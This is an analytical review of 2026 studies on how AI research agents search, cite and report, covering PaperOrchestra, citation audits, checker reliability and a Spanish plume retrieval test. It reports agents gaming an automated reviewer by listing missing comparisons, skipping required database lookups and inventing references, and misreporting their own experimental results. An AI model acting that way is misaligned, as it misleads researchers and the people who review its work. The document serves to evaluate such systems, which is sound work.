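Next, a program looks up each candidate in Semantic Scholar. It accepts a match if the titles score above 70 for similarity, based on how many characters must change to turn one into the other. A matching year adds points. The entry must also have an abstract and predate the conference's submission deadline. These checks should remove most invented references, but the similarity threshold is lenient. "Attention is all you need" and "Attention is not all you need" differ by four characters, so if Semantic Scholar lacked one, the program could accept the other in its place.

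The checks Song and colleagues describe in the paper for this step cover only the title, year, abstract and date limit, so relevance depends on the earlier search. On the project page, however, they write that the step verifies relevance as well as existence.

Finally, the writing model receives the abstracts of the verified papers and drafts the introduction and the related-work section. It may cite only these papers, and it must cite at least 90% of them. With 50 verified papers, PaperOrchestra may leave out at most five, while a human author could drop half of them as irrelevant.

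Another drawback of the plan is that the model states what is wrong with the existing methods before it has read about them, then searches for papers that support that claim. The search is less likely to find a paper showing that the supposed weakness is not a problem.

PaperOrchestra is also a poor safeguard against a missing comparison. Song and colleagues tell the planning model not to search for methods to beat beyond those in the experimental log. If the search finds a strong competitor, the writing model must describe it as concurrent, orthogonal or conceptual work. These rules prevent false claims that the paper's method beat another, which is sensible for a system that cannot run experiments, but they also allow a paper to omit its most important comparison.

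The revision step makes this worse because the model is not allowed to state limitations explicitly. The researchers added that rule after the system learned to raise its score from an automated reviewer by listing missing comparisons as limitations.

### The number of references

The table shows the average number of references per paper.

| | CVPR 2025 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 58.5 | 59.2 |
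| PaperOrchestra | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Single model call | 11.5 | 9.8 |

The AI Scientist cited about a quarter as many papers as the human authors did, even with a much newer language model than in the Siegen tests. This is much stronger evidence of under-citation than those tests, since it covers 200 papers and the result is nearly the same at both conferences. Fourteen references is more than the five that version 1 cited in Siegen, but the version, the language model and the task all changed, so it is unclear what caused the increase.

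PaperOrchestra's developers told it to look for 40 to 70 papers and to cite nearly all the ones it could verify, so a total near 50 mainly shows that it followed instructions. They gave the single call no target, and Song and colleagues don't report the obvious control of asking that call for 50 references too. They also don't test PaperOrchestra with a different search method. Without these tests, the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from planning, web search or asking for more papers.

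The longer bibliography does not take much extra time. PaperOrchestra took about 40 minutes per paper, compared with 35 for The AI Scientist and just over three for the single call.

### Why F1 barely separates the systems

Song and colleagues compared each bibliography with the human authors' bibliography. On the CVPR papers, PaperOrchestra had an F1 of 29.7% and the single call had 28.0%, although PaperOrchestra cited four times as many papers as the single call. The AI Scientist had 17.2%.

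The reason is easier to see if F1 is written in terms of counts. Let *m* be the number of references that match the human list, *g* the number the system generated and *h* the number on the human list. Precision is *m*/*g* and recall is *m*/*h*, so their harmonic mean simplifies to:

F1 = 2m / (g + h)

A short bibliography limits the F1 score. The AI Scientist generated about 14 references, and the human authors cited about 59. Even if all 14 matched, F1 would be 2 × 14 / (14 + 59), or about 39%. The maximum is about 33% for the single call and 90% for PaperOrchestra.

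The researchers do not report the number of matches, but their averages allow an estimate. They had a language model divide each human list into must-cite references, which the work directly depends on, and good-to-cite references, which give background. A CVPR paper has on average 14.9 must-cite and 43.7 good-to-cite references. The AI Scientist found 36.1% of the first kind and 3.3% of the second, which comes to 5.4 + 1.4, or about 7 matches. The same calculation for each system gives:

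| CVPR 2025 | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 ceiling | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 10 of 11 | 89% | 18% | 33% | 28.0% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 7 of 14 | 48% | 12% | 39% | 17.2% |
| PaperOrchestra | 16 of 48 | 34% | 28% | 90% | 29.7% |

The match counts, precision and recall are approximate, because an average of 100 separate F1 scores is not the same as an F1 score computed from averages. Working backward from the reported F1 gives nearly the same match counts (9.8, 6.2 and 15.8).

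The single call scored close to its ceiling because almost everything it cited was on the human list. PaperOrchestra found about six more matches but cited about 37 more references to get them. The gain in recall and the loss in precision almost cancel out in F1.

Low citation counts limit F1, although Song and colleagues say they inflate it and call the other systems' competitive F1 scores "a mathematical artifact." The AI Scientist cited about as few papers as the single call and scored far lower, so the single call's score comes from its high precision. Song and colleagues are right, however, that F1 hides a large difference between the bibliographies. A reader who wants an overview of the field would get much more from 16 matches than from ten, though the shorter list might suit someone who wants only the closest papers.

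### Must-cite and good-to-cite references

The must-cite group consists of the methods the authors compared with their own, the datasets and metrics they used, and the earlier work they built on. Everything else on the human list is good-to-cite. The table shows the share of each group that the systems found.

| | Must-cite, CVPR | Must-cite, ICLR | Good-to-cite, CVPR | Good-to-cite, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
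| Single model call | 60.8% | 48.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 36.1% | 33.7% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| PaperOrchestra | 63.6% | 54.5% | 15.9% | 16.4% |

Almost all of the extra references PaperOrchestra found compared with the single call were background, which is less serious to miss. It found on average nearly six more good-to-cite (background) references and 0.4 more must-cite ones per CVPR paper. It found 0.8 more must-cite references per ICLR paper.

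It also missed more than a third of the must-cite references, although many of them appear in the notes and the planning model has to list every dataset, metric and method for the search. Some papers may have failed the checks in Semantic Scholar, but the researchers do not report how many references were lost at each step.

The AI Scientist cited too few papers and also chose them badly. Its 14 references could have covered nearly all of the 15 must-cite papers, but they covered only about five. The single call covered nine with fewer references and, apparently, no search. An agent that looked up each method named in its notes might have done better.

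A language model assigned the labels, so the boundary between the two groups is uncertain. The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as the labeler and got must-cite figures no more than 2.4 points higher. This shows that the two models apply the definition similarly, but not that the papers' authors would agree with their labels.

### Is the human list the right standard?

About 32 of PaperOrchestra's 48 references were not on the human list, and F1 counts all of them as errors. Some may be padding to meet the 90% quota, and others may be as good as the papers the human authors chose.

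Researchers have the most freedom in choosing background references. Patel and colleagues, who made a similar division for their own benchmark, call the less important references "somewhat subjective" because they depend on how researchers frame the story of their paper. A good-to-cite recall of 16% therefore doesn't mean that PaperOrchestra found only 16% of the background worth citing. Interpreting the figure would require knowing how much of the list a second expert would reproduce, which Song and colleagues did not measure.

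Sahu and colleagues questioned human lists more directly by having a language model rate how relevant each reference was to the topic of the paper that cited it. The model rated only 51% of the human references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% and 88% for lists of the same length from the two best automatic rankings.

The test favours the automatic rankings, though, because the judge saw only the title and abstract of each cited paper, the same information the rankings used to choose their papers. Human authors also cite papers for reasons that an abstract doesn't show, such as to credit the training algorithm or software they used. Sahu and colleagues consider such citations defensible but are surprised that low-rated ones make up nearly half of human lists. They did not check the judge's ratings against those of human readers.

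Personal connections also affect what people cite. About 5.1% of the human references were to papers by the citing authors or their direct collaborators, compared with about 2% in the best automatic rankings. This explains little of the gap in relevance, because the share is small and the judge rated these papers slightly higher on average than the other human references.

The human-written reference list is a reasonable standard for must-cite references, since a paper that uses a dataset or compares itself with a method should cite the source. It is a poor standard for background reading, because a system that reproduced the whole list would also reproduce its authors' habits and omissions.

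*RWGBench*, a June 2026 test based on 100 computer science papers, reports that GPT-5.5 cited many more of the standard references when it received them in advance. Even then, it had trouble placing the citations, organizing the section and framing the new work.

### Quality scores from language models

To judge the text itself, Song and colleagues had two language models score each introduction and related-work section from 0 to 100. The criteria were coverage, relevance, critical analysis, the case for novelty, organization and citation practice.

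| Overall score | Gemini 3.1 Pro, CVPR | GPT-5, CVPR | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ICLR | GPT-5, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 71.1 | 53.7 | 75.2 | 55.5 |
| PaperOrchestra | 78.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 | 54.2 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| Single model call | 43.0 | 44.3 | 38.9 | 44.3 |

PaperOrchestra scored about as well as the human authors, and Gemini rated it above them at both conferences. Gemini also wrote the machine-made papers, so its ratings may favor its own style. GPT-5's ratings showed a much smaller difference between the systems.

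These scores depend partly on the reference counts. The researchers told the judges the average number of citations at each conference and instructed them to cap the coverage score, normally at 55, if a paper had less than half that number. The AI Scientist and the single call probably fell below that threshold nearly every time. In Gemini's CVPR scores, coverage and citation practice directly account for about 10 of the 35 points between PaperOrchestra and the single call. The rest comes from other criteria and from penalties, which may also reflect the short bibliographies. Organization contributes less than a point, and Gemini rated all three systems above the human authors on it.

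### What the human judges preferred

Eleven AI researchers compared pairs of papers without knowing who or what had written them. They made 180 comparisons covering 40 of the 200 original papers. For the literature review, they read only the introduction and the related-work section.

They clearly preferred PaperOrchestra to the other AI systems. Its share of wins was 50 to 68 percentage points higher than its share of losses. When language models made the same kind of comparison, PaperOrchestra also won more often than it lost, but by an exaggerated margin of 88 to 99 points.

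The judges preferred the human authors' review to PaperOrchestra's in 57% of comparisons, and PaperOrchestra won or tied the other 43%. This is a respectable result, but it does not support the scores that put PaperOrchestra level with or above the human authors. Song and colleagues acknowledge on the project page that a quality gap remains.

They also measured the correlation between the language models' preferences and those of the 11 researchers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

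| Correlation | Literature review | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with human judges | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 with human judges | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The agreement is fairly good for whole papers. For literature reviews, Gemini's preferences barely predict which review a researcher would prefer, and GPT-5's are only slightly better predictors.

Song and colleagues blame the models' bias toward machine-like writing. After reading examples, they concluded that language models give higher scores to text with visible structure, such as separate paragraphs for the problem, the gap and the solution, or a bulleted list of themes. The human experts preferred dense, factual text that reads as a connected account, which the models often marked down because it lacked the expected formatting. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not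 test it, for instance by reformatting the same review and scoring it again.

The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends checking each automated measure against the particular human judgment it stands for. The PaperOrchestra figures show why, since a researcher who saw only the correlation of 0.65 for whole papers might trust GPT-5 to judge literature reviews too.

### When language models agree with one another

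Song and colleagues treat the agreement between their two LLM judges as evidence that the automated results are stable, though two judges can agree because they share a bias. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 105 researchers make about 3,000 blind comparisons of literature reviews on AI topics within their own fields. The reviews were either human drafts or the output of nine AI systems.

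The experts ranked the human drafts first, but a language model from the Qwen family ranked them eighth out of ten on a sample of 500 comparisons. Its choice of the more useful review overall matched the experts' choice about 61% of the time, when chance would give about 50%, and matched the choice of a second language model, from DeepSeek, about 75% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time on this question, so differences in taste can't explain the language models' poor result. They agreed only 56% of the time on which review supported its claims better or suggested better research.

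Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the model's overall ranking and the experts', but their published ratings give about 0.64. This rises to about 0.97 when the human drafts are excluded, leaving nine AI systems. The model's main error was placing the human drafts near the bottom. A judge can be unreliable on a single pair and still rank AI systems well, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

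The language-model judges were probably right to rate PaperOrchestra's reviews above those of The AI Scientist and the single call, and the human judges agreed. The language models' scores are poor evidence that PaperOrchestra matches human authors, because such judges fail when comparing machine writing with human writing.

Showing a judge examples of expert decisions can help. When Zhao and colleagues gave the Qwen model earlier comparisons with similar structures or topics, along with research gaps taken from human drafts, the correlation rose from 0.467 to 0.792. They drew on the same set of 500 comparisons for calibration and evaluation, which may inflate the correlation, but they also report that the method worked on AI subfields it had not seen. They warn that a judge trained on expert taste could favour fashionable topics and familiar styles, and they recommend adding factual checks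 of claims and citations.

PaperOrchestra confirms that a paper with a similar title exists, but neither the system nor its evaluation on PaperWritingBench compares the sentences in a literature review with the full text of the papers they cite.

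## Mid-2026: audits of whether references exist and support the text

In May 2026, two research teams checked agent-written papers for references to publications that do not exist. Later that year, other researchers tested whether real sources support the sentences that cite them, which is harder to measure.

### Checking 75 bibliographies

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent of the same name built at Google and audit its papers alongside those of four other agents. Each agent wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as sending data cheaply through cloud networks, for a total of 15 papers per agent and 75 overall. All the agents ran on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

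To check a reference, a program looks it up by title and identifier in the scholarly databases Semantic Scholar, arXiv, OpenAlex and CrossRef. A language model then compares the whole entry with the records found, because an agent can attach a real identifier to an invented description. An entry that matches no record counts as hallucinated.

People reviewed every flagged entry and removed the false alarms, such as real papers that the databases had failed to return. This step matters. In *YouRA* (2026), a paper on another research agent, human reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 62 citations that an automated audit had flagged as nonexistent. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many invented references their program missed, so the true numbers may be higher than these:

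| Agent | Hallucinated references | Share | Bibliography entries per paper | Works cited per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 20.9% | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9.5% | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 1.5% | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0 of 159 | 0% | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 0% | 55.3 | 18.3 |

### References from memory and references from a database

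DeepScientist could search three scholarly databases and was instructed to get its citations from them. According to the logs of the writing stage, it did not do so in any of the 15 runs. It wrote every reference from the language model's memory, including a paper on coding agents by "Smith, J. and Doe, A." AI-Researcher also relied on memory, and one of its references lists "Doe, John" as the lead author of a 2022 conference paper.

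AutoResearchClaw retrieves papers from four services. Its three errors are the same entry repeated in three papers. The entry came from the developers' hand-made list of classic papers, not from a language model. The list includes a real paper by Ilya Sutskever and co-authors, "On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning", under the informal title "SGD with Momentum". A reader could probably still find that paper, but could not find the one by Smith and Doe.

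The two agents with no hallucinated references take their entries from database records. Version 2 of The AI Scientist stores the results of its citation searches before it writes the paper, and ScientistOne takes every reference from a Semantic Scholar record.

Gemini invented a fifth of the references when it could skip the search, and none when the program supplied the bibliography entries. Since the model was the same throughout, the program around it must explain most of the difference, and a search tool helps little if the agent can finish the paper without using it.

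### How ScientistOne reads before it writes

ScientistOne begins with two to four seed papers and follows citations in both directions, up to two steps away, to collect 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A language model scores each one from 1 to 5 for how relevant its method is and how closely its problem matches, and the system keeps about 500. If fewer than five papers score well enough, the system stops, because the seeds were probably a poor choice.

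The reading takes three rounds. In each, one agent picks papers from the pool, five others read the PDFs and take notes, and another groups the findings into research directions. The system aims for about 100 sets of notes. After choosing a direction, it follows citations again to fill gaps and reads another 20 to 30 papers. It then writes a research brief with 25 to 40 references before running any experiments.

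These steps should find earlier work that The AI Scientist misses by relying on keyword searches and abstracts, although the results still depend on the choice of seed papers.

ScientistOne also checks the citations in its draft. A language model judges whether the abstract of each cited work supports the sentence that cites it, and the system rewrites or removes sentences that fail. The check uses only the abstract, although the system may have read the full paper earlier. It could therefore reject a correct claim about a detail from the methods section, or accept a claim that ignores a condition stated only in the full text.

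Meng and colleagues do not report how well this check works for citations. Their audit tests only whether references exist, and they list citation support as an open problem.

### Citing too little and inventing references

Version 2 of The AI Scientist had the shortest bibliographies in the audit but no invented references. Citing too few papers and inventing references are therefore separate faults, and fixing one can make the other worse. Letting the model add papers from memory would lengthen the bibliographies but could introduce invented references. If a developer instead deleted every reference that failed a lookup, the invented ones would be removed, but DeepScientist's bibliographies would be about a fifth shorter.

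The audit also adds to the evidence that agents cite too few works, which had come mainly from the two versions of The AI Scientist. The other four agents cited between 9.3 and 23.5 works per paper. In Song and colleagues' tests, human authors at two leading conferences averaged about 59 references, far more than any of the five agents. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ and the audit has no human-written counterparts.

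ScientistOne's bibliography files hold 55.3 entries on average, but its papers cite only 18.3 of them, as the last column of the table shows. LaTeX, the typesetting system these agents use, normally prints only the entries that the text cites, so a reader would see about 18, and ScientistOne is not the exception it seems to be. AI-Researcher's papers cite more works than their bibliographies contain, so unless the automatic count is wrong, some citations have no matching entry.

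ScientistOne's total of 337 references is also hard to explain. Fifteen papers averaging 55.3 entries would have about 830, or about 275 counting only the cited works. AutoResearchClaw's total is also too low, at 196 instead of about 350. Counting repeated entries only once might explain the low totals, but the researchers counted AutoResearchClaw's one bad entry three times. The result of zero bad entries for ScientistOne is still credible because ScientistOne copies its entries from a database, but it is unclear which references the audit covered.

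A paper could have an error-free bibliography and still not compare its method with the right competitors. An automated reviewer that could search the literature would have accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, more than for any other agent. Across all the agents, one of the two problems it reported most often was a lack of comparisons with published methods.

### How firm is a result of zero?

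Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spark-to-Paper*, obtained a different result for version 2 of The AI Scientist. They looked up the 64 references in its 2025 workshop papers and could match 58 (91%). The match rate was 97.8% for eight human-written preprints, 81% for papers that a language model drafted in a single pass, and 99.5% for their own system, which verifies references before writing.

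Some unmatched references are probably real, since the human authors' lists also had a few. At the human rate, one or two of the 64 would have no match, which explains only part of the gap. Chance cannot explain the rest, because if 9% of version 2's references had been bad in the Google audit too, finding none among 159 would have been almost impossible.

However, the two tests examined different systems. The workshop papers came from the original program and older language models. For the audit, Meng and colleagues modified or created 16 source files to make the program work on their tasks, and ran it with a newer model. The audit's count of zero therefore applies to the adapted version. Yamada and colleagues, who built version 2, had reported occasional inaccurate citations, so users of the original should still check its references.

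### Three coding agents with the same instructions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested general-purpose coding agents instead of purpose-built research systems. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gives an agent a broad topic in computer science and a short guide to each stage of research, and leaves the rest to the agent. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, for a total of 117.

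The guides require agents to confirm on Semantic Scholar that a paper exists before citing it, and include a warning that fake citations undermine scientific integrity. They also suggest 15 to 30 references for a typical paper. AI reviewers looked up the references online, and two of the study's authors then jointly assessed every paper.

| Agent | Language model | Papers with a fake reference | Papers that misreport their own experiments |
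|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 8% | 5% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 36% | 31% |
| Kimi Code | K2.5 | 72% | 77% |

These percentages are shares of papers, so they are not comparable with the shares of references in the Google audit. A paper is counted if it has even one bad entry. If a paper has 20 references and each has an independent 6% chance of being fake, the chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. Kimi Code could therefore have reached 72% with a lower rate per reference than DeepScientist's 20.9%. Zhang and colleagues do not report the rate per reference, which would be higher if the fakes were concentrated in a few papers.

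They also define "fake" more broadly. A reference counts as fake if the publication does not exist, the authors are invented, or details such as the year are wrong. Some of the "fake" references are therefore real papers cited with errors.

The spread from 8% to 72% is still surprisingly wide, given that all three agents had the same instructions. The set-up didn't force them to do the lookups, so the result depended on whether each agent followed the guide. Codex mostly avoided fake references without a program to enforce the rule. The agents that produced more fake references also misreported their own experiments more often, although three agents are too few to establish a general pattern.

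A reviewer that reads only the manuscript can easily miss such problems. One automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference, even though more than a third of Claude Code's papers had a fake reference. After inspecting the code and results as well, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

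They also noticed that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when the agents' own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. No reference lookup would detect this fault. In those cases the search had found the newer methods, but the agent did not use them when designing the experiments.

Invented references also occur outside the work of fully autonomous agents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references entered preprints and papers in 2025.

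### When the source is real but the claim is not in it

Checking that a reference exists cannot detect a real source cited for a claim it does not support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through AI-Q, a deep-research system in which a researcher agent takes notes and an orchestrator agent uses them to write the report. In one case, the researcher invented a way of scheduling extra computing capacity, including commands that do not exist, and cited real official documentation as its source.

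In another case, the researcher gave figures for pension funds' investments in infrastructure. It had found the figures in other documents, but it cited only an OECD report that does not support them. The orchestrator then repeated the figures and the wrong citation. Citing the right source would fix this error but not the earlier one, because the software instructions are false. Checking only that the two cited documents exist would reveal neither error.

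*ReCite* (2026) describes a citation tool that takes references from academic databases to prevent invented ones and has a separate step to check for real papers cited for the wrong claim.

### The error rate depends on the checker

Checking by hand whether references support the text is slow, so researchers usually have a language model or a similar program do it. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the program used.

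Four open language models answered questions that require several papers. The models followed the procedures of two literature agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and, for comparison, also answered without either. Five automated checkers then judged whether the cited passages supported the answers. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. For the same answers, the strictest checker reported three to six times as many unsupported citations as the most lenient one.

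The researchers also ran the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset in which people had already decided whether the passage supports the claim:

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

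A strict checker catches nearly all the bad citations but also rejects many good ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that false alarms account for much of the rise from 3% to 18%.

It would be useful to correct for those false alarms and recover the true rate. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported citations, *a* the share of supported ones that a checker accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. The checker should then report:

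measured rate = u × b + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

But at its SciFact error rate, DeBERTa-NLI would have rejected 75% of the agents' citations even if all of them were good, and it rejected at most about 18%. The agents' citations must be much easier to confirm than SciFact's, perhaps because the models stay close to the wording of the passages. We therefore cannot use a checker's error rates on one collection to correct its results on another, and the true rate for these agents remains unknown.

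The checkers also often flagged different citations. On 300 cited sentences, three of them mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but their agreement on unsupported ones was only 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two checkers that each flagged 20 sentences would score 0.30 if they had only six in common. A user who removed every flagged citation would therefore get a different text depending on the checker.

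The apparent error rate rose severalfold when the checker was given only the beginning of the source passage, because the supporting statement often came later. Checks that use only an abstract, as ScientistOne's does, could overstate errors for the same reason.

### A limit on the errors that slip through

Goo and colleagues use an imperfect checker and set its threshold so that it should catch a chosen share of the unsupported citations. The method, called conformal prediction, needs a set of citations that people have already judged unsupported.

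The checker gives each of these *n* citations a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that support seems more likely. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they are willing to miss a share *α* of the unsupported citations, they take the score in position *k* as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The system then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 unsupported examples and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score.

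If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. The chance that it falls at or below the 90th score is therefore at least 90%. This holds however accurate the checker is, although an inaccurate checker will also flag many good citations.

In the main test, the method caught 90% of the unsupported citations in data it had not seen, matching its target. It flagged about 3% of citations from OpenScholar's procedure and 6% from PaperQA2's, so people had few to check.

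But those unsupported examples were easy, because each paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. Real citation errors often involve a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't make the claim. On SciFact's unsupported claims, which are closer to this, the same threshold caught only 37%, so 63 of every 100 bad citations would get through instead of ten. Raising the target to 98% increased the share caught to only 61%.

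Goo and colleagues report this failure and recommend resetting the threshold with examples from the system that will use it. That restores the guarantee, but people must first label enough realistic errors and then review more flagged sentences. The guarantee also does not cover whether the cited study is right or whether the agent left out a better one.

The test was narrower than a full audit of research agents. The models answered questions from supplied passages, so the test did not cover errors from bad searches. Most of the claims that were actually unsupported had no support in the other supplied passages either, so changing the citation would not have helped.

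### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents make a similar mistake when they report their own experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines 135 papers in which nine agents tried to extend recent work in physics, chemistry and related fields. An LLM judge had found that only 21 of them passed an integrity check. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents had invented their results or misreported real ones.

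The researchers took numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the files the agent saved. Of 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors and 158 had the right source. Of the remaining 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

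In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In others, it credited its own method with the baseline's result, or presented a single run as the average of three. One reported number came from a line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

An automated search of the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It repeats the comparison with slightly different numbers to test whether the match could be a coincidence. One paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000, a value that appears 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not accept the result.

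Human labelers agreed with 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers it accepted. But it accepts only about a quarter of all reported numbers, and most of those it leaves out are correct. A language model given the same evidence accepted far more of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The human labels are imperfect too, since five changed when the main labeler repeated 20 of the labels without seeing the earlier answers.

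The study does not cover the literature that the agents cite, but reference checks have the same weakness. A sentence can be wrong about a paper that exists in a database, just as it can be wrong about a number that exists in the files. Tracing a number also requires the agent's saved files, and only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

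### How often human authors get it wrong

Human authors also cite papers that do not support their claims. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, even when the author paraphrases. Baethge and Jergas (2025) found 46 studies of the problem in their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*.

An earlier analysis by Jergas and Baethge, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), combined 28 studies and put the total error rate at 25.4%. The rate was 11.9% for major errors and 11.5% for minor ones. Estimates varied widely between studies, but the lowest was still 6.7%.

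The total may be too high because of how researchers counted. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, points out that most studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although an article can cite one reference for several claims. If an article cites ten references for 20 claims and gets three claims wrong, the error rate is 30% per reference but 15% per claim. Mogull counted by claim and found a lower rate than the 20% to 25% in earlier reviews.

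Comparing these figures with the 3% to 18% for AI systems does not show that AI systems cite more accurately than people. The human figures come from published medical articles, whose authors had to find their own sources, and they include minor errors that an automated checker might miss. The AI systems answered questions from passages they were given, and the measured rate depended mostly on the checker.

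The human figures show that papers written by people also contain citation errors, so perfect citation is the wrong standard for judging an agent. For the same reason, an agent risks repeating an error when it relies on another paper's description of a source.

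## Second half of 2026: agents tested on finding and synthesizing a known literature

A citation audit covers only the papers an agent cited. To find out what the agent missed, researchers need a subject whose literature they already know in full. In November 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues published a test on such a subject. The test follows the same 102 articles from the first search to the finished review.

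### The Spanish plume as a test case

The meteorologist David Schultz, a member of the team, had led a 2025 review of how scientists use the term "Spanish plume". He and his co-authors searched for the exact phrase and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Four are about the plume itself, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mention it in passing. The test counts the 18 articles in the first two groups as "substantial".

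The 2025 review found that the name has caused confusion. In the original 1968 description, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Some later authors used the name for humid air near the ground, and others for the whole weather pattern. Anyone who reviews this literature has to notice that articles can use the name differently.

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested six AI tools on four tasks: finding the articles, reading each one, synthesizing them and proposing future research. They withheld the 2025 review from the tools. They ran the tests in July and August 2026, and each tool did each task only once.

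### Searching with and without a library login

Five of the tools searched for articles containing the phrase. Two of them, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its web browser. The researchers ran these two again after logging in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions.

| Tool | Language model | Articles found, of 102 | Found after library login |
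|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Before the login test, the five tools together found 57 articles. Each tool missed substantial articles as well as passing mentions, finding between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial ones. Gemini's output gave a total of 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the rest.

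Most of the gain from logging in came from Wiley journals, which published 62 of the 102 articles. After logging in, Codex found 53 of the Wiley articles, up from 21, and Claude Code found 53, up from 12. Blocked automated requests were another obstacle besides subscriptions. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The site did not block Codex, which found eight.

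The five tools also found only two of the 11 articles from the journal *Weather* that date from before about 2005. On Wiley's website, the text of *Weather* articles from that period exists only as scanned images, so a search cannot match a phrase inside them.

### Was access really the limit?

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that access rather than capability limited what the tools found. The login test supports this well because each agent used the same prompt with and without a login. But logging in also got the agents past some websites that had blocked them, so the test cannot separate the effect of subscriptions from that of blocks on automated visitors. The distinction matters to a library deciding what to pay for, though a missing subscription and a block both keep an agent from reading the article.

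A bigger weakness is that the researchers ran each search only once. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) shows how much repeated runs can differ. Seven deep-research agents each tried five times to find 19 older papers containing measurements of a heart-muscle protein. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most papers on average, but the share it found ranged from 37% to 74% between runs. GPT-5.5 found 38.9% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%.

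Codex's recall in the plume test rose by 39 percentage points after the login, about the same as the difference between Opus 4.8's best and worst runs. Claude Code's rose by 63 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Both agents also improved mostly on the same publisher's journals, so access very probably explains most of the gain. The differences between tools in the table are less reliable.

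Access does not explain all the missed articles. After the login, Codex found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and Claude Code only 39%, although both had the same subscriptions. Both agents still missed at least 20 articles. Before the login test, the other tools found 15 articles that Codex had missed, so at least some of the tools could reach them. The researchers did not control the login state in the same way for all five tools, so this last comparison is only suggestive.

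In another study, an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 had to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions from producing argan oil. A paywall kept it from opening the most relevant paper, but it also searched too little. After one unsuccessful search for energy data, it used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead, without trying the standard databases for such estimates.

Agents can also lose access for more trivial reasons. *PARIS* (2026) describes a group of agents that write systematic reviews, and reports a run without access keys for two scholarly databases. Semantic Scholar rejected the agents' requests, and they skipped both it and the engineering database IEEE Xplore. They had the full text of only 29 of the 123 papers in their review, compared with 56 of 100 in another run.

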